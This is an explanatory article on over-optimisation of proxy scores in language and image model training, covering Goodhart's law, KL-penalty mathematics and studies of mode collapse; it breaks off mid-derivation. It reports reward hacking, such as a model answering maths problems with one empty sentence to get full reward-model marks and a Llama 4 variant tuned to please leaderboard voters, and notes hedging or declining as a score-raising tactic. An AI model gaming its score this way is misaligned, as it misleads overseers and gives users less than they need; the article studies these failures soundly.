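# Over-optimised scores and sterile AI output: how to detect, trace and correct the failure

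## Why a score and the quality it measures come apart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to guide their actions. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

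This problem arises constantly in machine learning because developers can seldom compute what they want from a system. For example, nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is. Developers therefore train or select the system to maximise a number they can compute, the proxy score, and hope that it tracks what they care about, the target quality. It often does for a while. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the proxy score after this has stopped improving the target quality.

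Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets higher scores on new examples too, but the score is an imperfect measure of the quality we want. Fresh test data will expose overfitting, but it won't reveal over-optimisation if the tester grades the output with the same score.

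### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which a score and the quality it measures diverge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the paper in a post, *New paper* (2018), that illustrates all four with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks high scorers also tends to pick large errors. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is much shorter. In the extremal variant, selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the correlation. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal variant, someone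 mistakes a correlation for a cause, such as a person who notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball to grow. In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims manipulates the proxy, such as an aspiring professional who lies about their height because they know scouts look at it.

All four have counterparts in language models. Human ratings contain noise. A model under training can drift into text unlike anything the raters compared. Raters may favour long answers because they tend to contain more, and a model can then add length without adding content. Lambert recounts an example of the adversarial case in *Lecture 9*. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, for a version of Llama 4 tuned to please those voters. The publicly released version later placed far down the same leaderboard.

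### What selection on a noisy score does

The regressional variant is unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error, and it is also the easiest to work through. Suppose the quality of candidate answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score equals quality plus independent noise with the same distribution. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so if we draw 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4.6 on average.

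Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's lead. The winner's expected quality is about 2.3, which is half the winner's score, and the other 2.3 is luck. That is still better than a random pick, which would average 0, but a judge who could observe quality directly would have found a candidate at 3.24.

Selecting from more candidates still helps here. With a million candidates, the winner's score averages about 6.9 and its quality about 3.4. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give the general rule for normal distributions. Let *a* be the variance of quality, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. The expected quality behind a very high score is that score multiplied by the fraction (*a* + *c*) / (*a* +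 *b* + 2*c*). With equal variances and no covariance, the fraction is one half. It turns negative, making selection harmful, only if the error varies more than quality and is strongly negatively correlated with it.

Normally distributed noise alone makes the score exaggerate quality but does not make optimisation harmful. Whether optimisation does harm depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) compares normal errors with errors that follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which enormous values are rare but far more common than under a normal one. When quality has an upper limit and the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. As selection gets stronger, expected quality first rises and then falls sharply, back to the average of candidates picked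 at random.

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes into four grades:

| Grade | As selection on the score becomes extreme | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The score stays informative and quality reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed quality, light-tailed error |
| Benign | The score stops distinguishing among the top candidates, yet quality still reaches its maximum | Both normal, quality varying more than the error |
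| Weak | Expected quality stalls below its maximum | Light-tailed quality, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Quality falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest for the worst candidates |

The labels "strong" and "weak" have no settled definitions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong as soon as score and quality correlate negatively among the top candidates, so the rise and fall they describe is strong by their definition, although it is listed as weak in the table.

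A high correlation measured on ordinary outputs is poor protection if errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with such errors, a correlation of 0.99 between score and quality justifies selecting the top 14% of candidates but no smaller a share. Selecting the top 1% safely needs a correlation of 0.99995, and picking the best of 1,000 is ten times stricter than that. They also simulated a content recommender whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the score and the true goal correlated at 0.8, which would reassure many people. The algorithm that did best on the true goal achieved 56,539 on it, while the one with the top score achieved 986. They acknowledge that the simulation is a toy.

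Some gap between score and quality is unavoidable, but whether optimising for the score does harm depends on the tail of the error distribution and on how strongly the developer optimises. Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in training from human preferences because the score comes from a learned model of those preferences, but this claim is stronger than the mathematics supports. Nobody can determine the tail by inspecting a scoring model in advance, so developers have to measure whether harm occurs.

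### Qualities the score leaves out

A score can diverge from quality because of random error or because it omits something that matters. Omission causes problems even when the score has no random error. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that had to meet a target for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. While a factory is badly run, counting nails works well, since a better machine makes more nails without making them worse. The count stops working once the easy improvements have run out and the factory can make more nails only by making them smaller.

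A comment under the essay illustrates this with two variables. Suppose the true goal is *x* + *y*, limited resources require *x*² + *y*² ≤ 2, and the score measures only *x*. From a starting point well inside the limit, raising *x* also raises the goal. The goal is highest on the limit at *x* = *y* = 1, where it equals 2. Someone who keeps raising *x* past that point ends at *x* = 1.41 and *y* = 0, where the goal has fallen to 1.41.

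Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, a shared constraint limits how much of them all can exist at once, and the score covers only some of them. If optimisation settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource, which could then be used to raise an attribute in the score. The score would go up, so optimisation could not have settled yet.

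That may still be tolerable if the minimum is not very bad. A second theorem gives conditions under which every incomplete score eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, whichever attributes it covers. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns typically create these conditions, because each further gain in a scored attribute is worth less while the omitted attributes keep falling to make it possible.

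Adding the missing attribute to the score may not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a kitchen's score rises with both the number of meals it prepares and the satisfaction of its customers. Giving up satisfaction entirely still produces the highest achievable score, because the score trades meals against satisfaction at the wrong rate. The paper does not estimate how often this would happen, which would require knowing which wrong scores developers are likely to choose.

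Scores often leave out variety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in its score. A language model's score usually can't measure variety at all, because it rates one answer to one prompt. Suppose people ask for a name for a cat, and the scoring model gives "Miso" 0.81 and twenty other names between 0.78 and 0.80. A system gets the highest average score by answering "Miso" every time, because repeating an answer doesn't lower its score.

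Possible answers also compete for a limited resource, because a model's probabilities over them must sum to one. Raising the probability of "Miso" therefore lowers the total probability of the other names. The connection to the theorem is an analogy, since the theorem concerns attributes of the world rather than probabilities over text.

### Training a language model against a score

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from the internet and other sources. Post-training covers everything after that: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the classic post-training recipe.

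1. People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in this case), and developers train the pretrained model to imitate them. The result commonly serves as the reference model, the model as it was before score-driven training, from which developers measure drift.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a further set of prompts (33,000), and people rank them. This is the preference data.
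3. Developers train a reward model on the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the proxy score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model on more prompts (31,000). The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.
5. During step 4 a penalty restrains movement away from the reference model.

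The reward model in step 3 learns from comparisons. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers. If the first answer scores one point higher, the rater prefers it about 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities, and raw scores from different reward models are not comparable. Lambert describes the accuracy of such a model as "a proxy for a proxy". The model approximates a set of ratings, which only partly capture what users want.

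The penalty in step 5 uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the model in training and average the difference between each answer's log probability under that model and under the reference model. The unit is the nat. An answer that has become 2.7 times as probable as before contributes one nat, and identical models have a divergence of zero. The full training objective is then

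average score − β × KL divergence

where β, the regularisation strength, sets the weight of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves more room to chase the score. Lambert reports that most implementations of this kind of training still used such a penalty in 2026.

Optimising a proxy score is standard practice because it does improve quality at first. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

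Developers have since added many variants. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, replaces the reward model. Direct alignment methods train on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Several recent systems, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, train nine or more specialist models and then distil them into one. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and select among its outputs, as in the example with 1,000 candidates. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* treats this as the simplest form of optimisation and measures it on the same scale. Picking the best of *n* answers moves the distribution by ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, or about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates. Reinforcement learning can move the distribution much further. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarisation, it typically reached around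 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Moving that far by selection would take about 60,000 candidates.

### Two different failures

Over-optimisation can damage a language model in two ways. In failure (a), individual outputs get worse while the score rises. The model may have learned to pad its answers, or to repeat odd tokens that the reward model overrates. A held-out judge can detect this failure. The judge can be a human panel or a model, as long as it assesses quality and never supplied the training signal.

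Failure (b) is usually called mode collapse. Each output is still good, but the model concentrates on a few of the many acceptable answers. A held-out judge who reads one answer at a time will find nothing wrong with "Miso". You can detect the fault only by giving the model the same prompt many times and measuring within-prompt diversity, which is how much the answers differ.

The two failures also have different causes. Failure (a) occurs only when the score is wrong about individual answers, either through error or because it omits something. Failure (b) can occur even with a reward model that scores every individual answer perfectly, since that model would still favour the cat-namer with one name. Building a more accurate reward model may therefore not fix narrowing.

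Lambert makes a similar but different distinction, between quality that measurably falls as the score climbs and models that merely feel worse to use because they are "overly verbose, sycophantic, or rigid". The second group mixes the two failures. Verbosity and flattery belong under (a) because they are visible in a single answer, but rigidity may be visible only across many answers. A model can have both failures at once. Narrowing is sometimes not a fault, since a question with one right answer should get that answer every time.

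## What over-optimised output looks like

Researchers who train a system themselves know which score it was maximising, so they can compare that score with the output. Those who study a finished commercial model can see that its answers are repetitive, but they usually have to guess why. Both kinds of study help readers recognise over-optimisation, but only the first can show that a score was responsible.

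### A wedding in every story

In an early case at OpenAI, Paul Christiano and his team trained a GPT model to write positive text. A reward model supplied the proxy score by rating how positive each passage was. The team accidentally over-optimised the model for this score, and it began steering every story towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt. A 2022 blog post described the case, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour.

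The stories were not obviously broken, because the turn towards a wedding usually made sense. At least once, though, the model ended the story it was writing, inserted a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding party. People noticed the problem by trying many different openings from a fiction dataset and finding that they all led to a wedding. The model could still write fluently, but what happened in a story no longer depended much on how it began.

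There are two explanations for why weddings scored highest. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the people who rated the training texts consistently favoured wedding stories. Christiano instead blames the reward model, which was a weak judge of sentiment and probably rated weddings as positive with more confidence than it rated other happy events. The anecdote includes no measurements that could settle this. On either account, the score measured how positive the text was but not whether it suited the opening, so a wedding was the highest-scoring ending for any story.

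### Answers with nothing in them to mark wrong

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, produced a more extreme collapse in a controlled experiment. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The proxy score came from a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They also checked the final answers throughout training, without using the results as a training signal, so they could see whether the score and accuracy moved together.

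They ran the experiment with two process reward models. One, from the Qwen family, looks for the first mistake in a solution, and the researchers used the lowest step rating as the score for the whole solution. Within 100 training steps the score reached its maximum of 1.0, while accuracy fell to 0%. The model being trained now answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so the reward model had no mistake to penalise.

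The other reward model, from the Skywork family, estimates how likely a partial solution is to succeed, and its estimate at the last step served as the score. The score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The trained model wrote elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. A rephrasing test, described in a later section, suggests that 43% of the gain in score came from style. The two runs produced nearly opposite kinds of bad answer, so a tester who looks only for long-winded nonsense could miss empty answers.

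AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, so accuracy had little room to fall. The more informative result is that the scores rose nearly to their maximum without a matching gain in correct answers.

Padding is a more familiar result of training on preferences. Reward models that rate whole answers often score longer ones higher regardless of quality, according to earlier research that Tiwari and colleagues cite. They tested process reward models for this bias by making solutions wordier without changing the mathematics. Scores fell by an average of only 0.01 for the Qwen model and 0.03 for a larger Skywork model. The Qwen model passed this reasonable test for length bias but still gave full marks to an empty sentence. A test on ordinary answers doesn't show how a reward model will score the unusual answers that training against it produces.

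Over-cautious answers could arise much as the empty sentence does. If a reward model deducts more for a false statement than for a missing one, a chatbot can raise its score by hedging every claim, keeping to generalities or declining to answer. These answers reduce the deductions by giving the user less information.

### Images that all look alike

Image generators have similar problems. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator FLUX.1 Dev to maximise HPS-v2.1, a score learned from human preferences between images. They compared several training methods. One of these, Flow-GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method for image models, and it produced the highest score and the greatest loss of variety:

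| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1, the proxy score | 0.310 | 0.367 |
| A separate aesthetic score | 6.417 | 5.888 |
| Accuracy in showing what the prompt asked for | 0.663 | 0.517 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.044 |
| Similarity of faces (lower means more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 |

The loss was also visible in the images. The model drew nearly identical faces for prompts describing different people, and it kept to one look when the prompt specified "low key" lighting or "black and white". Chen and colleagues attribute this to biases in the score, which tends to be higher for smooth, glossy images. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt for a glossy image, that image's score fell.

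Two other learned scores, ImageReward and Q-Align, which the researchers had not used in training, rose slightly despite the damage. A tester who relied on them alone would have concluded that the training had worked. A held-out score can share the biases of the proxy score, particularly if both were trained on similar human preferences.

Chen and colleagues describe the problem as a loss of diversity, but much of it is also a failure of individual images (failure (a) in the previous section). Their benchmark has 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, styles, layouts or tones. If a user asks for a black-and-white picture and gets a glossy colour one, that picture is wrong on its own. To isolate failure (b), the researchers would need to generate several images from the same prompt. Because they designed the benchmark alongside their own remedy, the falls in aesthetic quality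 and prompt accuracy that they measured with other people's tools are useful corroboration.

Users of commercial products have complained of something similar. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* describes how images from the service Midjourney had a recognisable "Midjourney look", which became less of a problem when the company let users turn down the automatic styling. The essay is informed opinion and does not establish which score, if any, produced the look.

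### Jokes, names and favourite words

Repetition in a finished text model is easy to miss because each user sees only a few answers. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT by asking for a joke in ten different wordings, with a new conversation each time. After they grouped trivial variations together, 25 jokes made up about 90% of the total, and the top four made up about half. The most common, about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field", came up 140 times. All but one of the 1,008 jokes had a question-and-answer format.

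This is a clear example of failure (b), since most of the puns were fine individually. The cause is less clear. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human preferences, but Jentzsch and Kersting had no access to the model's internals or to the reward model. The top 25 were also existing jokes found word for word on the internet, so pretraining may explain part of the repetition.

The study describes a model from early 2023, and its figures are weak evidence about current ones. But in *Persona Generators* (2026), jokes from standard prompting still clustered around a few subjects, including skeletons, snails that walk into car dealerships, and atoms, also the subject of ChatGPT's fourth most common joke in 2023.

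Fiction has a similar problem with names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. "Elara" and "Elias" kept appearing, although the most common name varied by model. With ordinary prompts, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters on average. The popularity of names in real life doesn't fully explain this concentration. In French, "Leo" was the most common name in both the stories and birth records, but it went to 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of the babies.

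Asking for less clichéd names did not help. Forbidding each model's 20 most common names cut the share of characters with the top name to 8%, but other names then became overused. One of Google's Gemma models used "Hemlock" 44 times. The models also used more invented names, and in the English stories the share of characters whose first name appears in US records fell from 52% to 20%. A tester who searches only for a known list of overused names could therefore pass a system that overuses different ones.

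Recurring names don't prove over-optimisation either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research that traced the habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. A model can pick up such a habit by imitating examples, without any score rewarding it. Telling imitation from over-optimisation requires investigating the training process, as OpenAI did for its models' mentions of goblins, which a later section covers.

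Even single words show the effect. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) had models list words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families tested (Llama, Phi and Qwen). Switching models may therefore add less variety than people expect.

### Similar answers from different models

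*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on a much larger scale. It started with 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to pick out the 26,070 with many possible good answers. Creative writing was the largest category, at 58%, and about 15% asked for ideas. Others asked for advice, explanations or speculation.

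For the main experiment, the researchers selected 100 of these prompts. Three people judged whether each prompt was open-ended, and a majority said yes for 89 of them. The researchers then tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, including models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, with settings that allow considerable randomness (a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9).

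The answers were compared using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity between two lists is close to 1 when the texts are nearly the same. Pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole collection, mostly to different prompts, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Answers by one model to the same prompt were far more alike. For 79% of model-prompt combinations, the average similarity was above 0.8. Min-p, a word-sampling method meant to increase variety, reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, and 81% were above 0.7.

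Narrow prompts do not seem to explain the result. Average similarity was 0.800 for prompts that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. Models therefore gave only slightly more varied answers to the much more open prompts.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

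In another check, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to each prompt and took the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinctive way of answering.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison for these numbers and that the study has no human answers to compare with (see the section on measuring variety). They don't dispute that answers are concentrated. With prompts for metaphors on 12 topics, they found an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so some of this concentration may reflect human habits.

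Jiang and colleagues also did not compare models before and after post-training, so their results cannot show how much of the similarity comes from training on a score. They mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possible explanations for the overlap between models.

One part of the study concerns scores directly. It compared 31,250 human judgements of answers, with 25 people judging each item, with the ratings of six reward models. The models agreed less with the average human rating among answers that people considered about equally good. Some fall was inevitable, since correlations tend to shrink when the items differ less, but the result still fits the cat-name example in the previous section.

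### Signs to look for

A tester can look for the signs in this table before running any formal measurement. Spotting most of them requires reading many answers side by side, including answers to different prompts.

| Sign | Example | Which failure it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Stock openings | Two companies' models both write "Elevate your iPhone with our" | (b), because the phrase is acceptable in any one answer |
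| Fixed structure | All but one of 1,008 jokes use a question and answer | (b), and also (a) if the user asked for another form |
| Recurring names or images | "Elara" in story after story, or time as a river | (b) |
| Insensitivity to instructions | Every opening leads to a wedding, or a request for black and white has no effect | Both, because answers ignore the request and become alike across prompts |
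| Safe emptiness | A promise to solve the problem, with no solution | (a), because one answer is enough to reveal it |

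## Why training for a score reduces variety

The cat-name example in the first section showed that a model's output can lose variety even when its score is accurate. A little algebra shows how much variety to expect it to lose under given training settings.

### Maximising the score alone

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) states the general result for a model trained only to maximise its average score. If one output scores best, the optimal model produces only that output. If several outputs tie for best, it produces only those, and any mixture of them scores equally well.

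Korbak and colleagues point out that the result would hold even if the score matched human preferences perfectly and the training algorithm tried every possible text equally often. They cite earlier studies that found repetitive or less fluent output after this kind of training, in tasks including translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue.

They also consider the objection that a translator or summariser needs only one best output. They reply that the spread of a model's answers is still useful for judging how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

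### What the KL penalty changes

Developers usually add the penalty for drifting from the reference model that the first section introduced. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives output y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability of the same output, and R(y) its score. The objective is then

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all possible outputs. Three steps lead to the best possible π.

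1. Combine the two sums into one: −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].
2. The quantity π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) does not add up to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The objective now equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*.
3. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

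The optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and the score as new evidence. They conclude that the penalty explains how this kind of training can preserve a model's fluency and diversity. Later researchers accepted the formula but questioned whether the penalty preserves much diversity at the β values developers use.

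GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs. Z cancels, which leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β]

The ratio after training is the ratio before training, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in score.

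### Small differences in score

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, which score 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the better answer 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.01, it does so about 22,000 times as often. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio has 44 digits.

The same formula applies to the cat names in the first section. "Miso" scored 0.81. Suppose the other twenty names all score 0.79 and the reference model chooses evenly among all 21, so "Miso" starts with a share of just under 5%. Its optimal share is 6% at β = 0.1, 27% at β = 0.01 and practically 100% at β = 0.001. At the lowest β, the other names almost disappear because of a 0.02 difference in score, though few users would notice such a small difference in quality.

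Multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little on its own. To judge whether a system is at risk, a tester should compare β with the typical gap between the scores of several acceptable answers to the same prompt. A gap several times larger than β predicts severe narrowing.

When two outputs differ in both score and reference probability, β determines which one is more probable after training. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 outputs in which one good output scored 0.75 and another scored 1.0, but the reference model gave the first about 6.7 times the probability of the second. The formula predicts that the two are equally probable at β = 0.132, and that the lower-scoring output is more probable above that value and less probable below it. In the simulation, the switch happened between β = 0.15 and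 β = 0.10, as predicted. A developer could choose β to make these two outputs equally probable, but a third output would generally not match them at the same β.

Raising β a long way has a drawback too. In another of their simulations, stronger regularisation spread probability over more of the good outputs but also left more on bad ones.

### Equal scores

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, every correct answer usually scores 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential factor for two correct answers is then 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct solution nine times as often as another, the optimal model does too, whatever the value of β. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't increase the rarer solution's share of correct answers.

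With pass/fail scores, the optimum keeps the reference model's balance among correct answers, so a varied reference model leads to a varied optimum. Pass/fail scoring can't correct an imbalance that was already there. *Why does Reverse KL encourage mode collapse in RL?* (2026), a short online explainer, goes too far in concluding that these scores "structurally forbid" diversity.

Training can produce less variety than this optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave it full marks for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random starting points. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most, that number was 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula explains why training did not make the choice more even,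 but not why the less common number disappeared.

A more realistic test produced much milder narrowing. The same researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real chatbot prompts, using a reward model and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. Semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell only slightly, from 4.01 to 3.96 with GRPO and 3.88 with RLOO, and variety in wording rose. Training leads to the optimum if it continues long enough, but a short run may stop well before that.

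### Reversing the penalty

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over outputs from the model being trained. A developer can instead use the forward KL divergence, which averages over outputs from the reference model. This looks like a natural way to protect variety, because the penalty becomes very large if the trained model almost never gives an answer that the reference model often gives.

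Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering". GX-Chen and colleagues explain that this contrast comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both. A large language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so either divergence can lead it to match the target. The variety of its output then depends on how varied the target is.

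With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number larger than the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two outputs have equal scores, their denominators are equal and the reference ratio survives again. A 9 to 1 imbalance therefore stays at 9 to 1 under either penalty.

The direction does matter when scores are unequal. The table shows the results of both formulas for a model with two possible answers, which score 1.0 and 0.9 and have equal reference probabilities.

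| β | Ratio with the usual reverse KL penalty | Ratio with a forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

Forward KL concentrates probability far less sharply, but at β = 0.01 the better answer still gets about 95% of the probability. Switching the penalty can therefore reduce the loss of variety but not eliminate it. Developers may also be unsure which penalty they have used, since GX-Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that some versions of GRPO estimated forward KL by accident.

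### When raters disagree

In the examples so far, one answer was slightly better than another or they were equally good. But people often disagree about which answer they prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that when they do, training amplifies the majority's preference.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Under the preference formula in the first section, a reward model that predicts this split exactly must score A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, putting this difference into the ratio formula gives odds of (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) in favour of A. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the optimal model gives A about 98% of the time and B about 2%.

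Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the model's answers, and at 0.01 even a 51/49 split becomes about 98/2. The model's answers match the raters' preferences only at β = 1, again assuming a neutral reference model.

This matters most for contested questions. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% favour education and training, 15% favour a universal basic income, and 10% favour tax cuts to create jobs. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts that more than 99.99% of the model's answers will favour a higher minimum wage. Someone who consulted the model repeatedly would be unlikely to learn that 45% of people preferred another approach.

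The same process can remove harmless variety in wording. Even if a rater only slightly prefers one synonym to another, training can make the model choose it almost every time. Training can also make the model worse at solving problems. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another, the trained model may keep trying the first on a problem that only the second can solve.

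Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite research attributing much of this to random error. If A is better and the minority made mistakes, a model that nearly always gives A corrects for them. But the reward model can't distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference, because both can produce the same percentages.

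Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, while Korbak and colleagues say it preserves diversity. These views seem to contradict each other, but the formula is consistent with both. Without the penalty, the optimal model would give only the majority's answer, so removing it would make the narrowing worse. But at the usual values of β, the penalty is far too weak to keep the model's answers in proportion to people's preferences. To fix this, Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts that developers can adjust separately. A later section covers how well this works.

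### When raters favour familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference data contain another source of narrowing, which it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before, and to judge text truer and better when it is easy to process. Raters may therefore favour conventional answers even when less familiar ones are just as useful. The paper illustrates the result with a model that was asked for a coffee joke five times and gave the same pun each time, in which the coffee goes to the police because it "got mugged".

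They model the bias by splitting the score into true usefulness and familiarity:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. The log probability under the reference model stands in for familiarity, since a model trained on a vast amount of text gives ordinary phrasing a high probability. Putting this score into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β)

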